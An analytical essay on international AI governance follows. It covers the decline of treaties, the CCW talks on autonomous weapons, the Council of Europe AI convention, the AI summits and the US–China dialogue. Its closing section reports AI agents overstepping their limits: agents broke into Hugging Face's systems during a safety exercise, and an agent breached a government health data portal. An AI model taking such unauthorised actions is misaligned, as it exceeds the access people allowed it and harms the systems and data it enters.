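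Pauwelyn and colleagues think saturation may be part of the explanation, because treaties already cover many subjects. Saturation would not be an obstacle for extreme AI risks, on which no worldwide treaty exists. Kravik, a Norwegian foreign ministry lawyer, finds that states still regularly try to negotiate treaties, and that these attempts fail mainly because the traditional great powers cannot agree on new binding rules. If he is right, an AI treaty faces a more severe form of the same obstacle.

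The law of the sea has been an exception. In 2023 states adopted an agreement on protecting biodiversity in the high seas, which entered into force on 17 January 2026, according to the United Nations. Kravik says this field kept producing treaties because states broadly accept its basic rules, weaker states have enough rights under it to bargain collectively, and negotiators have avoided forums that decide only by consensus. Supporters of an AI treaty can choose a forum with voting, but the other two conditions are harder to arrange.

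While treaties declined, non-binding agreements multiplied. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, built the first databases of such agreements by the United States. They collected more than 3,000, partly through freedom of information requests to over twenty agencies. Although their collection is incomplete, the number of non-binding agreements in it is beginning to exceed the number of binding ones. Most of the officials and scholars they surveyed in other countries had seen the same trend. In Mexico, 70 per cent of the agreements that reach the foreign ministry for review are now non-binding, but the Dutch respondent had seen no increase.

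Most of these non-binding agreements are practical arrangements between government agencies on subjects such as finance, energy and defence. Few would ever have become worldwide treaties, so their number does not show how often declarations fail to lead to treaties. The reasons for choosing them matter more for AI. A US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to make a formal treaty, but needs no approval from Congress for a non-binding agreement. President Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year and President Obama about five. John Kerry, then secretary of state, was asked why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was not a treaty and replied that "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

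An American administration might therefore sign an AI charter because it expected the Senate to reject a treaty. A non-binding agreement can still be specific. Bradley and colleagues found that 58 per cent of the formal non-binding agreements in their database have a procedure for amendments and 65 per cent have terms for ending or leaving the agreement. The published Normandy Charter has no amendment procedure and no terms for ending or leaving it.

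### Whether treaties work

The sixth step, compliance, is worth counting too, because a charter that led to an ineffective treaty would have achieved little. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 quantitative studies of treaties and combined the results of the 82 that reported enough detail. The analysis covered 53 treaties, as a co-author explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*.

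Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. The convention on children's rights had the worst results, including an association with more child labour. Two of the largest intended effects on social and civil liberties came from a trade agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which was associated with less child labour and easier migration to new member countries. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman) summarises the details for policymakers.

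These results are less damning than the study's title. To compare very different outcomes, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A high value means that an effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but a large study can produce one even if the effect is small. Failure to detect an effect also does not prove that there was none. For example, nearly every country has ratified the convention on children's rights, so there are few non-members to compare with members. The effect of a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe would be even harder to measure.

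The team also compared treaty provisions for enforcement, complaints, oversight and transparency. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, showed some promise of making treaties more effective. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without it. This probably goes too far, because states may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. But the pattern matches the laboratory games, in which players gave up when they could see free riders but not punish them. A treaty would need both oversight and penalties, and the AI appeals have more to offer on oversight and reporting than on penalties.

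Studies found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or entry into force, a result more favourable to charters. Hoffman and colleagues infer that treaties work mainly through socialisation, as governments influence one another while they negotiate and commit themselves in public. A non-binding charter could produce some of that influence if governments negotiated it themselves. A less hopeful explanation for the larger effects is that governments sign when they have already decided to change their conduct.

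Larger negotiating forums also tended to produce weaker treaties, perhaps because each additional government wants something removed. That is a reason to begin talks on loss of control over AI with the few states that host the leading developers, and to invite the others once those states have a text that includes penalties.

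## Autonomous weapons: from guiding principles to the 2026 mandate

Governments have already tried the staged approach on one use of AI, autonomous weapons, which Article 7 of the Normandy Charter addresses. Once a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. The person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. The parties endorsed a set of principles in 2019 and agreed in November 2026 to write an instrument, but did not decide that it would be a treaty.

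### The eleven principles

In 2013 a UN human rights expert, Christof Heyns, urged states to halt work on autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules, and campaign groups founded the Stop Killer Robots coalition. That November the CCW's parties told their chair to convene an informal meeting to "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this field, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. After three such meetings, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. Despite its name, the group is open to every party, and most of those who speak are diplomats.

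In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The group did not accept the proposal, but it agreed on ten principles at the same session and added an eleventh a year later. The CCW's parties endorsed all eleven in November 2019.

None of the eleven principles prohibits any weapon, and most restate duties that states already had. International humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, for example, and states must review whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it. Others concern safeguards against theft and hacking, or the need for policymakers to avoid treating machines as people. The most important is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

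That made the principles easy to accept, and the governments that build the most advanced weapons accepted them. The principles therefore passed the second of the six steps more convincingly than any of the recent AI appeals did.

### A draft with no agreed legal status

The CCW review conference of December 2021 did not open treaty talks. According to HotNews' *ONU a ratat șansa unui tratat privind ”roboții ucigași”*, Russia, India and the United States were among the countries that doubted the need for a treaty. A campaigner expected supporters of a treaty, such as Austria and New Zealand, to start negotiating outside the United Nations, but they stayed in the CCW.

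In November 2023 the parties gave the experts a more precise mandate, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The chair called this a "carefully crafted formula" in a briefing, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* (Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament). An instrument can be binding or not, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same draft. Under the mandate, the experts also had to consider the example of the CCW's existing protocols, all of which are binding.

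The draft became known as the rolling text because the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept revising it. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a simpler description, in which the weapon selects and engages targets. The addition of "identify" could matter because a government might argue that its weapon is not covered if a person identified the target beforehand.

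Delegates also argued over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Campaigners usually ask for meaningful human control, while US policy refers to appropriate levels of human judgment. The draft phrase combines elements of both, and governments will differ about what a given context requires.

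As the draft matured, more states wanted to use it as the basis for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that 42 states said they were ready in September 2025. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number rose to more than 70 during one week in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the CCW among them, just over half of its membership.

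The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, the chair later told delegates, according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, called the elements a "solid basis" for work under the next mandate. Leaving the legal status open had kept reluctant states in the negotiations long enough to produce a text, but it postponed the hardest decision.

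### A deadline and four votes

In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres tried to speed up the talks by calling on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and that cannot be used lawfully, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. The ICRC's president joined his appeal later that year. The 2026 deadline was originally for finishing negotiations, though some news reports have since described it as a deadline for starting them.

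The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. The vote was 166 to 3 in December 2024 and 164 to 6 in December 2025, according to Owuamanam (2026), a humanitarian worker who argued on the ICRC's blog for a ban. The United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, voted in favour in 2024 but against in 2025, joining Russia, which had opposed every resolution.

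In the UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, states asked the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, another resolution received 163 votes in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The previous year's text had received 156 at the same stage.

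Voting in New York commits a government to less than declaring itself ready to negotiate on a particular draft, and far fewer states had made that declaration by August. Still, 163 states make up about 84 per cent of the UN's members, far beyond Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point. As with the nuclear ban, however, most of the critical states are missing.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a treaty to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, reported that about 100 states supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

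Russia was the most obstructive. On the first day it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, so delegates spent much of the week in closed informal meetings. The American position seems to have been more flexible. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, an aggregator article from the last scheduled day, reports that the United States proposed that any negotiations take five years. The ICRC and campaigners wanted one year, and France sought support for combining binding and non-binding provisions.

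The news agencies did not name China among the main opponents of the proposal. Since 2018 China has favoured a ban only on weapons that nobody can stop once launched and that meet several other conditions. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a treaty on those terms would change little.

By Friday night a compromise looked possible. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, which reproduces an AFP report, describes a draft that would have launched negotiations on a framework protocol. The protocol would mainly have codified existing humanitarian law for autonomous weapons and could have added rules where appropriate. An unnamed diplomat said only one delegation still actively opposed negotiating. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, suggested that other countries stood behind Russia.

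In the early hours of 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years. According to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026), the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate". A News reported that the experts can also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

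The word "instrument" in the mandate probably matters more than the verb. In 2019 the General Assembly also used "elaborate" when it set up the committee that wrote the cybercrime convention, but it told that committee to elaborate a convention. An "instrument" could turn out to be another political declaration. The mandate has a forum and a deadline but no decision to write a treaty, so it falls just short of the third step.

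| Date | What the CCW's parties asked for |
|---|---|
| **2013** | An informal discussion of questions about the technology |
| **2016** | Further work in a formal expert group |
| **After 2019** | Consideration of proposals and elaboration of possible measures |
| **2023** | Elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature |
| **2026** | An instrument by 2028, with a recommendation on its legal nature |

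Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" and that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year".

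These judgements differ mainly in their point of comparison. The new mandate is stronger than the 2023 one, as Nakamitsu's reading implies, but much weaker than most states wanted. Tegmark's version is a little unfair, because the experts now have to produce a text, not just discuss one.

### Voluntary rules for military AI

During the CCW talks, the United States also promoted non-binding rules for military AI more broadly. In February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea organised the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), representatives of 57 governments, including the United States and China, agreed on a call to action, promised to continue the dialogue and invited states to develop national strategies and principles.

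At the same summit, the US State Department presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, with twelve sets of practices such as rigorous testing and steps to minimise bias. A Stop Killer Robots official called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine a treaty. A week later, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and called for binding rules. Shaffer and Pollack describe this kind of contest between rival texts.

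No government had publicly endorsed the American declaration by October 2023. A revised version issued the following month gained endorsements, but it dropped the commitment to human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons. That commitment was probably the most valuable clause in the original, and it is close to what the Rome Declaration now calls for.

| Text | Endorsements | Notable absences |
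|---|---|---|
| **Call to action, The Hague, February 2023** | 57 | Russia (not invited), Brazil, India, Israel, South Africa |
| **Political Declaration, revised November 2023** | 58 by the end of 2024 | China, Russia, India |
| **Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024** | About 60 | China |
| **Declaration of principles, A Coruña, February 2026** | 35 of the 85 countries attending | United States, China |

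Support for the voluntary texts fell by about two-fifths between the Seoul and A Coruña summits. The change of administration in Washington explains part of this, but it doesn't explain why China endorsed the first summit's text and neither of the next two. Some governments evidently became less willing to state any limits on military AI, whether binding or voluntary, and a charter would meet the same reluctance.

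### Preparation or delay?

The 2019 principles arguably prepared the ground for a treaty. They established that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for them, so drafters did not have to argue either point first. In May 2023 the United States and six allies submitted draft articles on prohibited weapons, the protection of civilians and accountability, compiled from conclusions that the expert group had already endorsed. Agreed soft law can evidently supply material for a treaty, although these seven governments meant their articles to clarify existing law and did not want new duties.

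The guiding principles may have delayed a treaty. By 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile had already asked for treaty negotiations. States adopted principles instead, and eight years later they still have no treaty mandate. Opponents of a treaty could also use the principles to argue that existing law was sufficient.

The principles did not satisfy the governments that wanted a treaty. Austria and Brazil proposed treaty talks again in 2026, with far more support than before. The main opponents had resisted a treaty before the principles existed and would very likely have blocked one without them.

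A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. The last of the eleven principles describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for dealing with autonomous weapons. By endorsing this principle, treaty supporters helped keep the subject in a forum where their opponents had a veto. The 2026 mandate could have a similar effect, because governments that might join talks elsewhere now have a reason to wait until 2028.

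The principles probably made the draft easier to write but did little to change which states were willing to be bound by it. Most of the delay came from the consensus rule and the military interests of the states that used it.

### The consensus rule and the way out

The CCW's practice of consensus lets any of its 128 parties block a decision. A reluctant government can therefore slow the talks in several ways without defending its position on weapons, for example by objecting to observers, as Russia did. Procedure has displaced substantive discussion before. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* noted that the parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

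Each CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a state can avoid a protocol's legal duties by not joining. Blocking the protocol prevents a standard that others could hold against that state. Finnemore and Sikkink would expect this from a government that thinks norms have some force even on states that have not accepted them.

A serious argument for consensus, however, is that it keeps the countries that build the weapons in the negotiations, and a text they helped write is more likely to influence them. Consensus produced the ban on blinding lasers, but armies had not come to depend on those lasers, whereas autonomous weapons become harder to give up each year. Owuamanam cites a loitering munition that reportedly attacked retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 without a human authorising the strike, and the weapons have since spread to other wars. More armies would have to give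 up weapons they already use under a treaty in 2028 than under one in 2018.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. After the CCW failed to agree on cluster munitions treaty talks in November 2006, Norway invited willing states to Oslo three months later, and they adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. The United States, Russia and China did not join. Supporters could also turn to the General Assembly, and last October's vote was well above the two-thirds majority that a conference would need to adopt a text.

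Either route could produce a treaty quickly, but that treaty would have a weaker effect than the landmine ban. If Brazil and Austria renounce autonomous weapons, their civilians are no safer from a country that keeps them. The treaty could still forbid its parties to build, buy or export such weapons, and it might make using them more embarrassing for countries that don't join.

The two routes can be combined. The experts could work on the text in Geneva until 2028, and supporters could announce now that they will take it to the General Assembly if one or two states block it. The General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty after consensus failed. Such an announcement would give Russia and the United States a reason to bargain over the wording, because a veto would no longer prevent a treaty. The threat would be more credible if a government also offered to host the final conference and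 set a date for it, as Canada did for landmines.

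## General AI principles, the Council of Europe convention and talks on extreme risks

Outside the military field, the Council of Europe has already followed an ethical charter on AI with a treaty. The Council is a human rights body of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and its treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments have discussed extreme risks separately, at four AI summits, at the United Nations, and in talks between the United States and China.

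### From a charter for courts to a convention

In December 2018 the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, a body of government-appointed experts, adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems. Its five principles were respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency and fairness, and user control. Under the last principle, people should be told if an AI system has processed their case and should be able to object, so that a court hears it directly.

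The charter was practical advice for courts and software companies. The push for a treaty came from other parts of the organisation. In September 2019 the member governments set up a committee, CAHAI, to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. While CAHAI was working, PACE, the Council's assembly of national parliamentarians, asked the governments for a legally binding instrument that would cover the whole life cycle of AI systems, address everyone involved and include mechanisms to ensure that states carried it out. A second committee, CAI, took over in 2022 and wrote the treaty.

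All 46 Council of Europe members negotiated the convention, along with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States and the Vatican, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. China and India did not take part. After a first reading, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) combined provisions that delegates had provisionally accepted with the committee chair's own proposals. That December, after the second reading, the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft that still left every provision open. The ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024).

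That was about five and a half years after the charter, compared with a median of 14 years for the General Assembly's human rights declarations. The speed owes more to the organisation than to the charter. Writing human rights treaties is a large part of the Council of Europe's work, and this one is number 225 in its series. The Council had the staff, the committees and ministers who could issue a mandate. The court charter may have helped to establish AI as a subject for the Council, but the treaty would very likely have come without it. The drafters of the Normandy Charter have no such organisation to support them.

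### What the convention requires

Each party to the convention must ensure that activities in the life cycle of AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its principles cover dignity, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must have access to relevant information and a way to complain. Parties must also assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, taking account of how severe and likely the harm is.

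The convention largely lets governments choose how to meet its requirements, and it creates no court or inspectorate. The parties would meet in a conference to discuss how the treaty was working, and each would report to the conference within two years of joining and regularly after that.

The treaty's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party can either apply the same principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU will rely on its own AI Act, according to the declarations in the Dutch government's treaty database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity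 to limit the treaty's effect. This activity is not fully exempt, since governments must still address the risks from private companies, but the treaty sets no minimum standard for doing so. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes how the treaty covers public and private bodies partly to its origin in the Council of Europe.

The convention does not cover national defence. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though they must still respect international law. The convention also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

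The convention therefore does little to address extreme risks. It has no provision on weapons of mass destruction or loss of human control, and it excludes many of the military projects and laboratories where those dangers are most likely to arise. A government could cite its duty to assess risks to justify regulating a very dangerous commercial model. It must also consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but it decides for itself which ones do.

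### What the earlier principles contributed

Two sets of intergovernmental principles appeared between the court charter and the convention. In May 2019, 42 governments adopted the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them a month later. In November 2021, the 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time.

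| | Court charter, 2018 | OECD principles, 2019 | UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | Convention, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human control** | Right to object to AI processing and have a court hear the case | Safeguards for human intervention; since 2024, means to override or decommission harmful systems | Life-and-death decisions should not, as a rule, be left to AI | Oversight suited to the context; a way to complain |
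| **Bans** | None, but "extreme reservations" about some uses, such as profiling in criminal cases | None | No social scoring or mass surveillance | Duty to consider whether a ban or moratorium is needed |
| **Private companies** | Addressed directly | Addressed directly | Addressed directly | Each party chooses how to cover them |
| **Follow-up** | Monitoring by those who apply it | Shared data on national policies | Periodic reports by states | Reports to a conference of the parties |

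The convention's clearest borrowing is its definition of an AI system, which repeats the OECD's November 2023 revision almost word for word. Negotiators can take a long time to agree on what counts as AI, and the Normandy Charter leaves the question to the authorities. The convention's general principles also closely resemble those in the earlier texts, although ideas such as fairness and accountability were by then too common to trace to any single text.

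The convention leaves out the strictest clauses of the earlier texts. UNESCO's members agreed that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, but the convention only calls for each party to consider bans. The court charter's right to object and go before a judge became a general duty to provide procedural safeguards under the applicable law. The drafters could hardly have kept that clause unchanged, since the convention covers far more than courts, but their replacement is weaker.

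UNESCO's sentence on life-and-death decisions is probably the most valuable precedent for a peace charter. China and Russia accepted it in 2021, and Article 7 of the Normandy Charter makes nearly the same demand without citing it. The sentence's words "as a rule" leave room for exceptions, and accepting a recommendation committed those governments to little. Still, a drafter who quoted the sentence could point out that both governments had already approved it.

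### One ratification in two years

The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and ten signatories joined that day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, among them Canada, Japan and Switzerland, but only the EU had ratified it. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the Council of Europe received the ratification at a ministerial meeting in Moldova on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

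The convention is not in force, although some websites describe it as such. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, which leaves the 15 other member states that have signed to supply the missing three. The convention would take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so even if four more ratifications had arrived in December 2026, it could not have entered into force before April 2027.

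The delay has ordinary causes, such as the need for parliamentary approval and new domestic laws. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, describes a less innocent one suggested by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh. He calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments gain credit by signing, while ratification would start a conference that interprets the treaty and monitors how they carry it out.

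Jimoh's explanation is plausible, though two years is not unusually long for a treaty. The convention is stuck at the fifth of the six steps, even though it has flexible duties and broad exclusions. The same parliaments would have to accept much more in a treaty with firm limits on the most capable AI systems.

### Four summits

The first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, concentrated on the most capable models. The United States and China both endorsed its declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul six months later, ministers named specific dangers, including AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight. They also planned to work out, before the next summit, the thresholds at which such risks would become severe. (Companies made separate voluntary commitments.)

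At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, governments did not agree on any thresholds. The French hosts had shifted the emphasis to economic opportunity, inclusion and sustainability. The United States and Britain refused to endorse the summit's statement, for opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the text did not do enough to address national security. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 continued this shift with a declaration about access to AI and its benefits.

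| Summit | Endorsed by | Treatment of severe risks | US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Park, 2023** | 28 states and the EU | Catastrophic harm from the most capable models | Both endorsed |
| **Seoul, 2024 (ministers)** | 27 states and the EU | Weapons, loss of oversight and a plan for shared thresholds | Only the US endorsed |
| **Paris, 2025** | About 60 states and organisations | General support for safe and secure AI | Only China endorsed |
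| **New Delhi, 2026** | More than 80 states | General support for secure and robust AI; voluntary initiatives | Both endorsed |

Support grew as the language on severe risks weakened, partly because later hosts invited more countries, many of which cared more about getting access to AI than about controlling it. The United States refused the Paris text but accepted the New Delhi one, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of progress towards a treaty on extreme risks. The Seoul ministers came closest to what negotiators would need, because a shared threshold could have settled which systems a treaty covers.

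### The United Nations and the developers' letter

The United Nations offers the widest forum. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, which is to publish an annual report on the evidence about AI. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel may not prescribe policy, and the dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs, not a negotiated text. Governments that disagree about rules can therefore take part easily, but the meetings cannot produce a treaty mandate by themselves.

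The panel could still help if its experts narrowed the disagreement about when AI becomes dangerous. Governments might then find a promise of restraint easier to keep, as players in the laboratory games did when they knew the threshold. However, the United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, while 117 voted in favor. Its representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

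"Pacing the Frontier", the developers' appeal that followed the Rome Declaration, is somewhat credible because a slowdown in automated AI research would restrict the signatories' own work. But it is little evidence of what each company would do alone, since a developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Only governments could impose the same limit on rivals in different countries.

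### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials have talked about AI dangers on and off since their leaders met near San Francisco in 2023. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a disappointing first round in Switzerland in 2024. According to people who attended, the Chinese delegation dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then U.S. national security adviser, said that China naturally saw any proposed limit on a capability as "a trap". The two governments still reached their understanding on nuclear weapons that November.

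The Trump administration let the talks lapse at first. Its interest revived in spring 2026, when the AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model could break into computer systems. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced a dialogue between the two governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Washington had not issued a similar statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* appeared.

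The first session took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Around the leaders' summit that month, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese statements continued to refer to AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

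The hard part of a US-China channel for AI incidents is deciding when to use it. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) entering computers in either country without permission. The two governments would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to justify using the channel. Each would first need rules requiring its own companies to report incidents.

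The channel was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Officials were relying on direct contact with one another. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that he also said in the same interview that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The second version is far narrower, because a drone that picks its own target is not a major operation. Both versions require human involvement, which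 is weaker than human control.

The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. The understanding is still the broadest statement on military AI that the two leaders reportedly share, and it goes beyond nuclear weapons. Negotiators would need a published text before they could build on it.

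None of these efforts has reached the third step, a negotiating mandate.

| Process | Furthest point reached | What the next step would take |
|---|---|---|
| **Summit declarations** | Second step: governments endorsed texts | A decision to negotiate, with a forum |
| **UN panel and Global Dialogue** | Before the first step: a forum without a draft | A text on extreme risks |
| **"Pacing the Frontier"** | First step: a private appeal | Endorsement by governments |
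| **US–China incident channel** | Agreed in principle; no published rules | Written rules on what to report and when |
| **US–China understanding on military AI** | Leaders' agreement, described differently by each side | A common text |

### What the two governments say about limits

The Trump administration objects in principle to international control of AI. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated the point in New Delhi, where he argued that bureaucracy would keep people from benefiting from the technology. Bessent adds that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He does not think the understanding on military AI affects that competition.

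Some agreement is still possible despite these objections. *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, in Mint, lists Bessent's aims for the dialogue with China as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning of serious incidents. A modest treaty could include all four without limiting what American companies may build.

China says it wants more international governance of AI, preferably through the United Nations. After the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains in November, VOA reported that China's foreign ministry opposes "closed, exclusive groupings" and says AI should benefit all humanity. In May, the ministry had said that the two leading AI powers should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance. China has not proposed a binding limit on the most capable models, and its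 support for governance partly reflects its objection to export controls. An expert in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thinks Beijing has a real incentive to support safeguards against misuse and cyberattacks, and expects it to speed up the use of AI agents at the same time.

### Did the agent incidents act as a shock?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents built with OpenAI's models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In both cases AI systems acted outside the limits people had set, though neither incident was a catastrophe of the kind the charters warn of. If shocks move governments towards rules, these incidents should have had some effect.

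They probably shaped the US–China channel, since what happened almost exactly matches the trigger Triolo considered likely. They cannot have started the dialogue, because China announced it in May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Concern about Mythos better explains the decision to start it.

Domestically, the United States relied on voluntary measures. On 16 October three federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). A week earlier, the White House had called on companies to disclose incidents immediately.

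EU leaders put AI on the agenda of their November meeting amid concern about dependence on American technology, after Washington had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks in June (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week*, 2026). The European Parliament went further that month, voting 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, to call for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The resolution mainly concerns AI in public institutions and does not oblige governments to negotiate (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*).

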